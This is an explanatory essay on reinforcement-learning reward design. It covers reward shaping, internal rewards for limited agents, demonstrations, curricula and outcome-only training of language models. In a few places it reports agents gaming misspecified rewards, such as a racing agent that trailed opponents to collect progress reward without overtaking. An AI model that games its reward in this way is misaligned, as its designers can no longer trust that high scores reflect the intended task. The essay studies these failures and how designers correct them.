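For example, one participant gave the agent 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for each step on which it was both. The best policy for that reward was to stand at the water and drink, which could collect almost 60 points in an episode without the agent ever eating. The participant had ranked the situations from worst to best, as most of the others did. But the agent adds up its rewards, so a mildly good situation can be worth more than a very good one if the agent can stay in it longer. Only 30% of participants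 mentioned anything of this kind, and a ranking seems reasonable to someone who overlooks it.

The experiment also showed that people tune rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them rejected a reward that led an agent to score about 138,000 points over its training, and submitted one that led an agent using the same algorithm to score about 1,000.

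In a separate test, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent did while learning from each. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. They also compared 107 of the participants' rewards across four algorithms. The outcome-only reward was the best for two of the algorithms.

The study shows that people add hints out of habit as well as need, and that even people with training often get them wrong. Its task was small and didn't need hints, so it doesn't show whether hints do more good than harm when an outcome-only reward fails.

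Hints helped Sony AI train a program to race in the video game Gran Turismo, a much harder task. According to Mathewson, a reward for progress around the track gave the program quick feedback for driving fast and staying on the road. But when an opponent was fast enough, the program learned to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a collision. The designers fixed this by adding a reward for overtaking. The program went on to beat champion players, though its designers said they had spent a lot of time working out what to change.

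### Which rewards teach quickly?

Designers can sometimes speed up learning without hints by stating the outcome differently. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compares rewards in a 60-position corridor, where the agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.95. Walking straight from the start to the goal has a value of about 0.0485, and wasting one step first reduces this to 0.0461. The agent can easily miss a difference of only 0.0024 while its estimates are still rough. If it instead receives −1 for every step, wasting one step makes a difference of 0.0485, which is twenty times as large.

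The penalty also improves exploration. An agent usually starts with a value estimate of 0 for every action. If only reaching the goal is rewarded, the estimates stay at 0 and the agent wanders at random until it happens to get there. With a penalty for each step, the estimate for an action falls below 0 once the agent has tried it, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. Sowerby and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons that, in tasks where actions have predictable effects, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of situations when only the goal is rewarded, but no faster than the square of that number when each step is penalized.

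If the designer wants the agent to be quick, as in the textbook's maze, speed is part of the goal, so a penalty for each step isn't a hint about how to achieve it. But the penalty only works if the episode continues until the agent succeeds. In the 20-choice task, a mistake ends the attempt, so an agent that lost 1 per choice would get the most reward by failing immediately.

Rewarding subgoals gave mixed results. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the corridor and penalized the agent 0.7 at each one, compared with 1 at other positions. The agent learned more slowly than without the subgoals, but it learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal.

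The better rewards came from an optimisation program that requires the right action for every situation as input. The program can therefore help an agent learn quickly only if the designer already knows a solution. The experiments were also small, and nearly all used a single learning algorithm.

### Measuring a robot's progress

In much recent robotics work, researchers try to replace the designer's handwritten hints with a general way of measuring progress. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this research in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. They point out that a reward for success at the end doesn't show whether the robot is currently getting closer to the goal, standing still or undoing its earlier progress, and they describe four main ways to produce a reward that does show this.

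| Approach | Where the reward comes from | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing model | A model trained on images and text rates how well the scene matches the task | The rating isn't a calibrated measure of progress |
| Learn from order or comparisons | Later moments in successful recordings count as closer to the goal | Time passing isn't the same as progress |
| Train a model to judge progress | The model learns from examples labelled with progress | Large models can be too slow to run at every step |
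| Generate a program | A language model writes code that calculates the reward | The code can miss whatever its variables don't measure |

The second approach works poorly when a robot spends a long time lining up a part before inserting it, because the robot may be working well while its distance from the goal barely changes. A model that treats time as progress will also reward a robot for standing idle. When a robot has to move several objects, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second, so a model given only the current image, with no memory of earlier steps, can't determine how much of the job is left.

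A progress estimate is close to a value function, so using it as the reward replaces a goal with a forecast, as a bonus for captures does in chess. *ProgAgent* (2026), which calls handwritten rewards a bottleneck and highly prone to reward hacking, limits this danger by rewarding the robot when estimated progress rises and penalizing it when the estimate falls. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding this kind of reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The method also corrects for situations that resemble those in successful videos but that the robot has never explored, because a learned model may score these too highly.

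Other researchers automate the trial and error. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes a reward program, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the program based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites newer systems of this kind, including RF-Agent, which searches a tree of possible rewards, and REvolve, which evolves them using human feedback.

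Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward may improve a robot's behaviour without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate measure of progress may be useless for controlling a robot. If so, a search for the most useful reward won't necessarily find the one that best describes the task.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

The theoretical defence of hints starts from the difference between the score a designer uses to judge an agent and the reward the agent trains on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) draw this distinction in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Like the textbook, which Barto co-wrote, they compare the designer to evolution.

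Let $h$ be the full history of an agent's life and $F(h)$ the designer's score for it. The best reward, out of a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, is then

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\big]$$

where the average covers all the environments the agent might face. To find $r^*$, the designer lets an agent learn from each candidate and keeps the one with the highest average score. The agent tries to maximise $r$ and never needs to know $F$.

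Singh and colleagues tried this on an earlier version of the food-and-water task. They tested 3,240 rewards, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and scored the agent by the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best results came when the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry only. When the difference was much larger, agents spent so much time near the water that they ate too little.

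The best reward was therefore a hint, since the designer's score gave no credit for drinking. Few designers would get it exactly right by guessing, which fits with how often Booth and colleagues' participants went wrong.

In another experiment, the food was inside boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. A reward for eating could not teach the agent anything during that time. The best reward encouraged it to open boxes anyway, so it was ready when the food appeared.

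### The agent that kept missing the worm

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, make a more specific claim, which is that a separate reward helps because agents are limited. An agent may be unable to plan far ahead, remember what it has seen or represent its surroundings accurately. They write $R_E$ for the designer's own reward, $R_I$ for the internal reward on which the agent trains and $\theta$ for the agent's other settings, such as how far it plans. With those settings fixed, the best internal reward is

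$$R_I^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return under } R_E \mid \text{the agent } (R, \theta) \text{ acts}\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ includes $R_E$, so a perfect search can never do worse than the designer's own reward, and the interesting question is how much better it can do.

Their second experiment simulates a bird on a grid with three corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can plan any distance ahead, but it can see the worm only when they are in the same place, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

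| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Trained on the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unlimited agent, which tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | About 23,000 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did about 700 times worse than chance. Sorg and colleagues don't explain why in detail, but the rules suggest a reason. The bird plans from a record of what has happened in each place. Once it has eaten a worm at the end of a corridor, it has a record of worms appearing there, but may have none for the other two corridors. So it keeps going back to the one place where the next worm can't be. The worm stays at the end of another corridor, where the bird never looks, so the bird never learns of its mistake. A bird that moves at random eventually wanders into the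 right corridor.

The best internal reward combined a small reward for eating, weighted 0.147, with a much larger bonus for doing something the bird hadn't done recently, weighted 0.989. If $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, the bonus is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

An action the bird took one step ago earns no bonus, while one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9 of the full bonus. The bird therefore keeps moving through the corridors and eats the worms it comes across.

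The bonus works because it makes up for the bird's missing memory. The bird doesn't know which corridor it has just checked, but its reward depends on that information and makes a return visit less attractive. The unlimited agent keeps the same information in its record of the world and uses it better, eating 55% more worms. A designer who could give the bird a memory would do better to add one than to change the reward.

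Sutton and Barto use a similar bonus themselves. In an agent called Dyna-Q+, they add $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to the reward, where $\tau$ is the time since the agent last tried an action and $\kappa$ is a small constant. Booth and colleagues cite this as a case of Sutton and Barto disregarding their own advice. The case is mild, since the bonus doesn't encode a belief about how to solve any particular task. But it changes what the agent is trying to maximise, and in the worm experiment it accounted for most of the reward.

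### Do hints stop helping as agents improve?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a separate internal reward, because it could already do as well as possible with the designer's. As agents become less limited, the advantage of a separate reward should shrink.

Their first experiment supports this. Here the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it moved at random whatever its reward was. When it could plan eight steps ahead, it could always reach the worm, and no internal reward improved on the designer's. At planning depths between these, the best internal reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

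Other experiments tested birds with inaccurate pictures of their surroundings. In one, the bird couldn't tell apart two positions inside a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept going in and out of the same side, expecting to come out on the other side some of the time, and averaged 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalised the bird for entering places where its predictions were often wrong. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and averaged 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 averaged by the best possible agent that avoids the room. The same reward worked well in a different world, where a strong wind blocked the short route.

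This kind of hint can evidently carry over to a new environment if the agent has the same weakness there. If the agent changes, the theory gives no reason to expect the old hint to keep working. This may partly explain why the ranking of rewards changed almost completely when Booth and colleagues changed the discount factor or the algorithm. They call it overfitting, but if the right reward depends on the agent's limits, a different agent should often need a different reward.

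The conjecture remains unproved, and most of the evidence comes from small grids that the researchers designed to show the effect. The exception is a standard task in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the tip's height helped the arm learn at all but the coarsest level of detail in its value estimates.

### Does this refute the maxim?

In Section 17.4 of their textbook, Sutton and Barto accept Sorg and colleagues' result that an agent with limited computing power, information or time may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. Yet one page earlier, they warn against rewarding subgoals and recommend putting an initial guess into the value function instead. They don't say how a designer should choose between the two pieces of advice.

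The result refutes the maxim if we read it as a rule for every training reward. The bird with the designer's reward was rewarded for exactly what the designer wanted, yet it ate about two worms, and more practice wouldn't have helped.

But the optimisation first needs a separate score that records what the designer wants, and the maxim still holds for that score. If the score gave the bird credit for touring corridors, the search might select a bird that toured and never ate. Booth and colleagues similarly advise practitioners to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

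The theory also supports only hints that a designer has tested against the score. Trying each of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 rewards for a single lifetime takes 243 million steps. This is easy on a small grid but impossible on most real robots, where designers have to rely on judgement or a simulator. A handwritten hint may still be worth using there, as it was for the racing program, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

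The kind of limit the agent has also matters. The agents in the food-and-water task used Q-learning, which in theory would find the best policy for the plain reward if they lived long enough, so the thirst penalty mainly saved time. No amount of time would have made up for the bird's missing memory. When time is short, designers can weigh more training against the risk of a bad hint. If the agent lacks a capability such as memory, they can try to add it directly and compensate through the reward only when they can't.

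Even if the conjecture is right, designers may still use hints as agents improve. How much a hint helps depends on how hard the task is for the agent, and designers tend to give more capable agents harder tasks. A robot that no longer needs hints to pick up a cup may need them again when someone asks it to clear the whole table.

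## Can starting points, curricula or demonstrations carry the knowledge instead?

Designers can often help an agent without changing the reward. They can give it a first guess about which situations are promising, show it how a person does the task, or let it practise on easier versions first. One kind of hint has the same effect whether it is put in the reward or in the value function, so the maxim makes no difference for hints of that kind.

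### A first guess at the value

In section 17.4 of their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers who face a sparse reward to leave it alone and add a guess to the value estimate. Their equation 17.10 is

$$\hat v(s, w) = w^\top x(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $v_0(s)$ is the designer's guess for situation $s$, $x(s)$ is a list of numbers (features) describing the situation, and $w$ is a list of weights that training adjusts. If the weights start at zero, the first estimate equals the designer's guess.

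For example, a designer might guess that each point of extra material in chess is worth 0.1. A program that is 3 points ahead then starts with an estimate of 0.3. If a point turns out to be worth 0.06 in the program's games, training moves the weight on material from 0 to −0.04, and the estimate falls to 0.18. But training can correct the guess only by changing the weights on the features. If the guess also adds 0.2 whenever the queen is in the centre, and no feature records where the queen is, no weight can remove the 0.2.

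Sutton and Barto warn that an initial guess at the values won't always speed up learning. One reason is that a low guess discourages the agent from trying actions it needs to try. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that estimates below the true values can lead to the exponentially long search that Koenig and Simmons found when only the goal is rewarded. Estimates that start too high avoid this if actions have predictable effects. A designer who guesses low out of caution may therefore do more harm than one who guesses too high.

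### Hints that the agent pays back

The added rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe all have the same form. The designer gives every situation a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, it receives an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the agent gains whenever the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls, so going in a circle earns nothing. Subtracting 3 for each of the bicycle's steps back is a simple case. Over a whole episode, the potentials in the middle cancel:

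$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final situation has a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode began. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

In the chess example, the potential could be 0.2 for each piece the program has captured, and 0 once the game is over. Each capture still adds 0.2, but the last move subtracts the total, which is 0.6 for the 3 captures in line A and 1.8 for the 9 in line B. The scores return to 0.2 and −0.4, their values without a bonus, and the program chooses line A again. If the designer doesn't set the potential to 0 at the end of the game, the program keeps its bonuses and goes back to line B.

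The hint still helps because the agent receives the extra reward long before losing it. The ideal potential would be the true value of each situation under the best policy. The extra reward would then be Laud's opportunity value.

Even rewards for subgoals are safe in this form. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent on a grid has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, losing 1 for every step. The potential after $n$ flags is

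$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps needed for the whole task. If $t$ is 50, the potential starts at −45, each flag raises it by 10, and reaching the goal raises it by the last 5. Every successful run collects the same 45 extra points, however long it takes, so the agent still does best by being quick. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

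They also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer knows nothing more about the environment. The exceptions are changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

Even with the guarantee, potentials are not easy to choose. In *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, Brys and Taylor discuss an extension in which the potential also depends on the action. If the designer gives one recommended action a potential of 1 and everything else 0, the agent receives a shaping reward of −1 when it takes that action, so the hint discourages the action it was meant to encourage. They also note that most papers on shaping use hints whose scale was heavily tuned beforehand, and the published learning curves leave out the experience used for that tuning.

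### The same hint in two places

Wiewiora proved that a potential in the reward has the same effect as different starting Q-values, the estimates that a Q-learning agent learns. He compared two agents that keep their Q-values in a table. One receives the extra reward $F$. The other does not, but its starting Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. If both learn from the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

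To see why, suppose a capture takes the program from a position with potential 0 to one with potential 0.2, with no discounting and no other reward. The first agent's estimates are all 0 and it receives a reward of 0.2, so the outcome is 0.2 above its estimate. The second agent receives no reward, but it already values the new position at 0.2 and the old one at 0, so the outcome is also 0.2 above its estimate.

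The two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if they choose by comparing Q-values within a situation, because adding the same number to every action's Q-value in that situation doesn't change the comparison. Nearly all common rules for choosing actions work this way, including always taking the highest-valued action and usually taking it but occasionally choosing at random.

Wiewiora's proof covers agents with a separate table entry for each situation and action, and he left tasks with continuous situations as an open question. The same algebra does apply to equation 17.10, though. Write $f(s)$ for the learned part of the estimate, which could be a neural network. The temporal-difference error, which drives the learning, is then

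$$r + \gamma\,[f(s') + v_0(s')] - [f(s) + v_0(s)] = r + [\gamma\,v_0(s') - v_0(s)] + \gamma f(s') - f(s)$$

The first bracket on the right is $F$ with $v_0$ as the potential. Given the same experience, the learned part therefore receives the same corrections whether we use the textbook's recommended guess or a potential-based reward.

This narrows what the maxim can sensibly forbid. If a designer rewards captures and subtracts that reward at the end of the game, moving the hint into the value function changes nothing. The maxim matters when a hint adds permanent reward, as it did for taking the pawn that was bait. If the designer had used a potential that returns to 0 by the end of the game, experience would have corrected the mistake.

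The equivalence also means that a potential-based reward can slow learning, just as a bad first guess can. Neither can help an agent that reaches the goal too rarely to learn from it. This problem is most severe for robots, and researchers usually deal with it by showing the robots what to do.

### Demonstrations and corrections

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real robot arms on a dozen tasks, including plugging memory cards into a motherboard and fitting a belt around pulleys. The reward was 1 when an image classifier judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. (Tasks that involved grasping also had a small penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.)

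In the HIL-SERL system, an operator first steers the robot arm through the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse if the robot gets into trouble. Half the data for each training update comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and half comes from experience collected during practice. The operator's knowledge affects which experiences the robot learns from, but the reward still determines which actions count as good.

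Luo and colleagues tested on three tasks how much each kind of help mattered. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitation without the reward | 29 | 41 | 46 |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With an outcome-only reward, the robot learned nothing in the time available until people helped it, and then it learned to outperform their examples. HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all twelve tasks, while imitation averaged 49.7%, even though the imitating robots had the same amount of practice and correction for most tasks. HIL-SERL also took 5.4 seconds per task on average, against 9.6 for imitation. The system discounts later rewards, so the robot gets more reward for finishing sooner and learned to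 be fast without being shown how. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

Demonstrations can hold an agent back when the training method ties it to them too closely. Luo and colleagues also tried a method that keeps pulling the robot's actions towards 200 demonstrations. It succeeded in 8% of attempts at the memory card task, 18% at the dashboard task and 72% at the flipping task. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2018) offers one remedy, in which the agent copies a demonstrated action only where it estimates that action to be more valuable than its own choice.

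Corrections can also mislead the robot. If the operator often takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the value function overestimates the value of the situations in which the robot was struggling, so Luo and colleagues advise short, specific corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to the labour of having an operator present and uses automatic interventions instead, for example when the arm is about to hit an obstacle. *ReF-HIL* (2026) keeps the operator and 20 demonstrations per task, but uses the human actions to shape the value estimate, where Sutton and Barto would put such knowledge.

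Older experiments had similar results. Brys and Taylor reproduce results from Smart and Kaelbling (2002), whose wheeled robot earned 1 for reaching a target and −1 for hitting an obstacle. The robot needed to watch fifteen example drives before it could reach the target by itself, and after about two hours of training it drove about as well as the researchers could steer it. In a 2011 experiment with simulated football players keeping the ball from opponents, less than three minutes of demonstrations cut the training needed to reach a set standard from 13.5 hours to between 7.9 and 10.1. All the agents, including those that had seen no demonstrations, ended up better than the human demonstrator, so here the demonstrations mainly saved time.

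### Easier versions of the task

A curriculum is a series of tasks that get harder as the agent improves. The idea goes back to Skinner's shaping of animals. As Laud explains, a trainer who wants an animal to press a lever first feeds it for approaching the lever, rather than waiting for it to press the lever by accident. Sutton and Barto recommend the same for programs, because whether a reward is sparse depends partly on the agent's current policy. The trainer starts with a reward the agent can already earn and gradually changes it into the real one. Early rewards may well be hints, but they are gone by the end, so later training can correct what the agent learned from them.

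The designer can also keep the reward fixed and change where the agent starts. In the task of 20 choices in a row, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it starts with 19 choices already made correctly, it needs about two attempts to learn the last one. It can then start with 18 made, and so on back to the beginning, which takes about 40 attempts in all. This is as fast as rewarding every correct choice, though the agent is still rewarded only for success.

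Smart and Kaelbling's simulated robot shows how much the starting point matters in a more realistic task. It had no examples to learn from and no obstacles to avoid, and it started out pointing straight at the target. From one metre away, 46.2% of runs reached the target within a week of simulated time, but from three metres only 18.7% did. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) developed this idea by starting simulated robots near the goal and then farther and farther away, in tasks that included getting a key into a lock.

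Someone has to put the agent near the goal, which is easy in a simulator but harder with a real glider or a half-assembled shelf. A curriculum also requires design decisions, such as what counts as easier and when to move on. The agent stops getting rewards if the steps are too large and wastes time on what it can already do if they are too small.

### Pretraining as a starting policy

Language models have by far the largest starting policies in use. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It is then already a policy, because it gives a probability to everything it might write next. When companies start rewarding the model for correct answers, it can already solve some of the problems. A pretrained model often solves mathematics problems, whereas the robot arms in the table never succeeded with only a reward.

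This doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards for the hardest questions. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score of

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is correct, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so training makes the correct solution more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the very problems from which it would have to learn something new.

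### Can outcome-only training get beyond its starting point?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether rewarding correct answers gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has probability $1 - (1-p)^k$ of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts.

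The two ends of this measure can move in opposite directions. Imagine a test with two problems:

| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

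The original model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics only rarely, but it produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied doesn't take a model beyond its original abilities. By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model did better than the original however many attempts each was given.

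If they are right, a starting policy can limit what an agent learns, much as a hint in the reward can. But they studied only open models of at most 32 billion parameters and did not settle whether much more training would change the result. The original AlphaGo also found move 37 even though it started from human games.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that pass@256 falls but disputes what the fall means. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. Late in one training run, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

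Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues' result, because an average can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

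The losses matter because a starting policy is useful only while the agent keeps what was good in it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but rare. Rare correct answers are valuable to anyone who can run the model many times and check the results.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of solving a long problem shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem in about 1 of 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will nearly always produce no solution. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. The model can then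 solve a problem that was practically out of reach, though it has only become more reliable at steps it could already take.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained a small model on school arithmetic, planted mistakes in its working, and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did about equally well at all 13 stages of training. They take this as a sign that training hadn't changed how the model represents errors. Yet pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The rise was only three problems out of 128, and the first measurement came after 200 steps of training, so it is weak evidence on whether the trained model could solve problems the original couldn't.

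A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus between the two sides that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. That gives designers a reason to extend the model's abilities before they apply the reward. In a controlled study with artificial reasoning tasks, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks, with the same total computing power.

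Cai and colleagues use a curriculum to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They give the model 256 attempts at every problem, repeat this three times, and sort the problems into five levels by how soon a correct answer appears. They then pick 10 problems that the model barely solves and 10 that it just fails to solve, and train it on a teacher's worked solutions to these. Next, they choose a range of levels for ordinary training with a reward for correct answers, and start the process again. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than in the five original models, while ordinary training alone had lowered it by 0.5 points.

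Because a teacher supplied some of the solutions, this result doesn't show that rewards for correct answers can take a model that far by themselves. Yue and colleagues had already found that a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can solve. But 20 problems at a time is very little teaching, and the reward never had to include a hint. The designers used their knowledge to choose the problems, and Cai and colleagues don't claim that their way of choosing them is the best.

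## Can the action space or a built-in controller carry it?

Starting points, curricula and demonstrations influence what an agent learns first, but the agent can usually learn to behave differently later. Designers can also build their knowledge into what the agent is able to do, by choosing which actions are available, giving it a working controller to correct, or fixing part of its policy's structure. These methods don't change the reward, but some restrict the agent more than a reward could.

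### Torques or target angles

In chess, the rules determine which actions exist. In robotics, the designer has to choose them. One option is to let the agent set a torque (turning force) at every joint. Another is to let it set a target angle, and have a simple built-in controller turn the joint towards that angle with a torque of

$$\tau = k_p\,(\hat q - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $\hat q$ is its target angle, $\dot q$ is its turning speed, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are constants. The joint behaves like a damped spring. With $k_p = 100$, a joint at rest 0.2 radians short of its target gets a torque of 20. If a shove leaves it 0.3 radians short, the torque rises to about 30 without any new decision by the agent.

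In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) compared these two kinds of action and two others, target speeds and simulated muscles. They trained flat, jointed figures of a biped, a dog and a raptor to imitate reference motions, for the equivalent of about six days each. The table gives some of the final scores, out of a maximum of 1.

| Motion | Torques | Target angles |
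|---|---|---|
| Biped running | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Biped walking | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Dog bounding | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Raptor running, from a hand-made reference | 0.61 | 0.95 |

Target angles also led to the fastest learning on most of the seven motions, and their advantage over torques tended to grow with the complexity of the body. They mainly change which movements are easy to find. They rule out very little, because an agent can usually produce a particular torque at a given moment by choosing a target far enough from the joint's current angle.

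However, this experiment rewarded matching a reference motion, so the designers had already decided how the figure should move. Target angles are a natural way to express a pose. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested target angles on walking tasks with no motion to imitate and found a much smaller advantage. Agents that used them often learned faster at first, but could end up with less reward than agents that set torques.

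### Whole behaviours as actions

An action can also be a complete behaviour that keeps responding to the robot's situation. For example, Matarić's puck-collecting robots only had to choose among four built-in behaviours, such as wandering and going home.

Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, measured what this can gain and cost. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal as quickly as possible without touching the walls. From a map, they calculated two policies that both lead to the goal. One steers the robot directly away from nearby walls, and the other steers it along them. The agent learned only how to mix the two:

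$$a = [1 - k(s)]\,\pi_1(s) + k(s)\,\pi_2(s)$$

The number $k(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from place to place. If one policy points north and the other east, the agent can go north, east or in any direction in between, but it cannot go south. Singh, Barto and colleagues give conditions under which every mixture of the two policies takes a robot safely to the goal, provided the robot can change speed instantly. Their simulated robot had limited acceleration, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for it, but restricting it to these mixtures still makes crashes less likely.

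In two rooms joined by a corridor, the agent learned to follow the walls in one room and keep away from them in the other, which was faster than doing either throughout. A second agent controlled the robot's acceleration directly. It needed more than 20,000 trials to do as well as the first agent after 100, and it crashed into walls more than 200 times, but its final policy was 6% better.

The restriction causes the 6% loss, and Singh, Barto and colleagues argue that safer and faster learning often justifies it. That seems right for an expensive robot, but a designer might prefer the extra 6% for a simulated robot, whose crashes do no damage.

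The textbook makes the same point about "options", which are policies with a rule for when to stop, that an agent can choose as if they were single actions. On page 463, Sutton and Barto say that planning with only some of the possible options finds the best policy within that restricted set, which may not be the best overall. But planning can be much faster, because there are fewer options to consider and each can cover many time steps. If the set also includes all the low-level actions, planning still finds the best policy overall. A designer can therefore add behaviours without removing any, though the agent then has more to choose from.

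### Correcting a controller

Factories already have controllers that do most of a job well. In residual reinforcement learning, the agent learns only a correction to such a controller:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + f(s)$$

The base controller stays fixed, while training changes $f$. If the base moves a gripper 3 cm to the right when it should move 1 cm to the left, the agent can learn a correction of 4 cm to the left. If the correction can be any size, the sum can be any action, so the agent can learn to cancel a bad controller completely. If the correction is limited to 1 cm, the gripper still moves at least 2 cm to the right.

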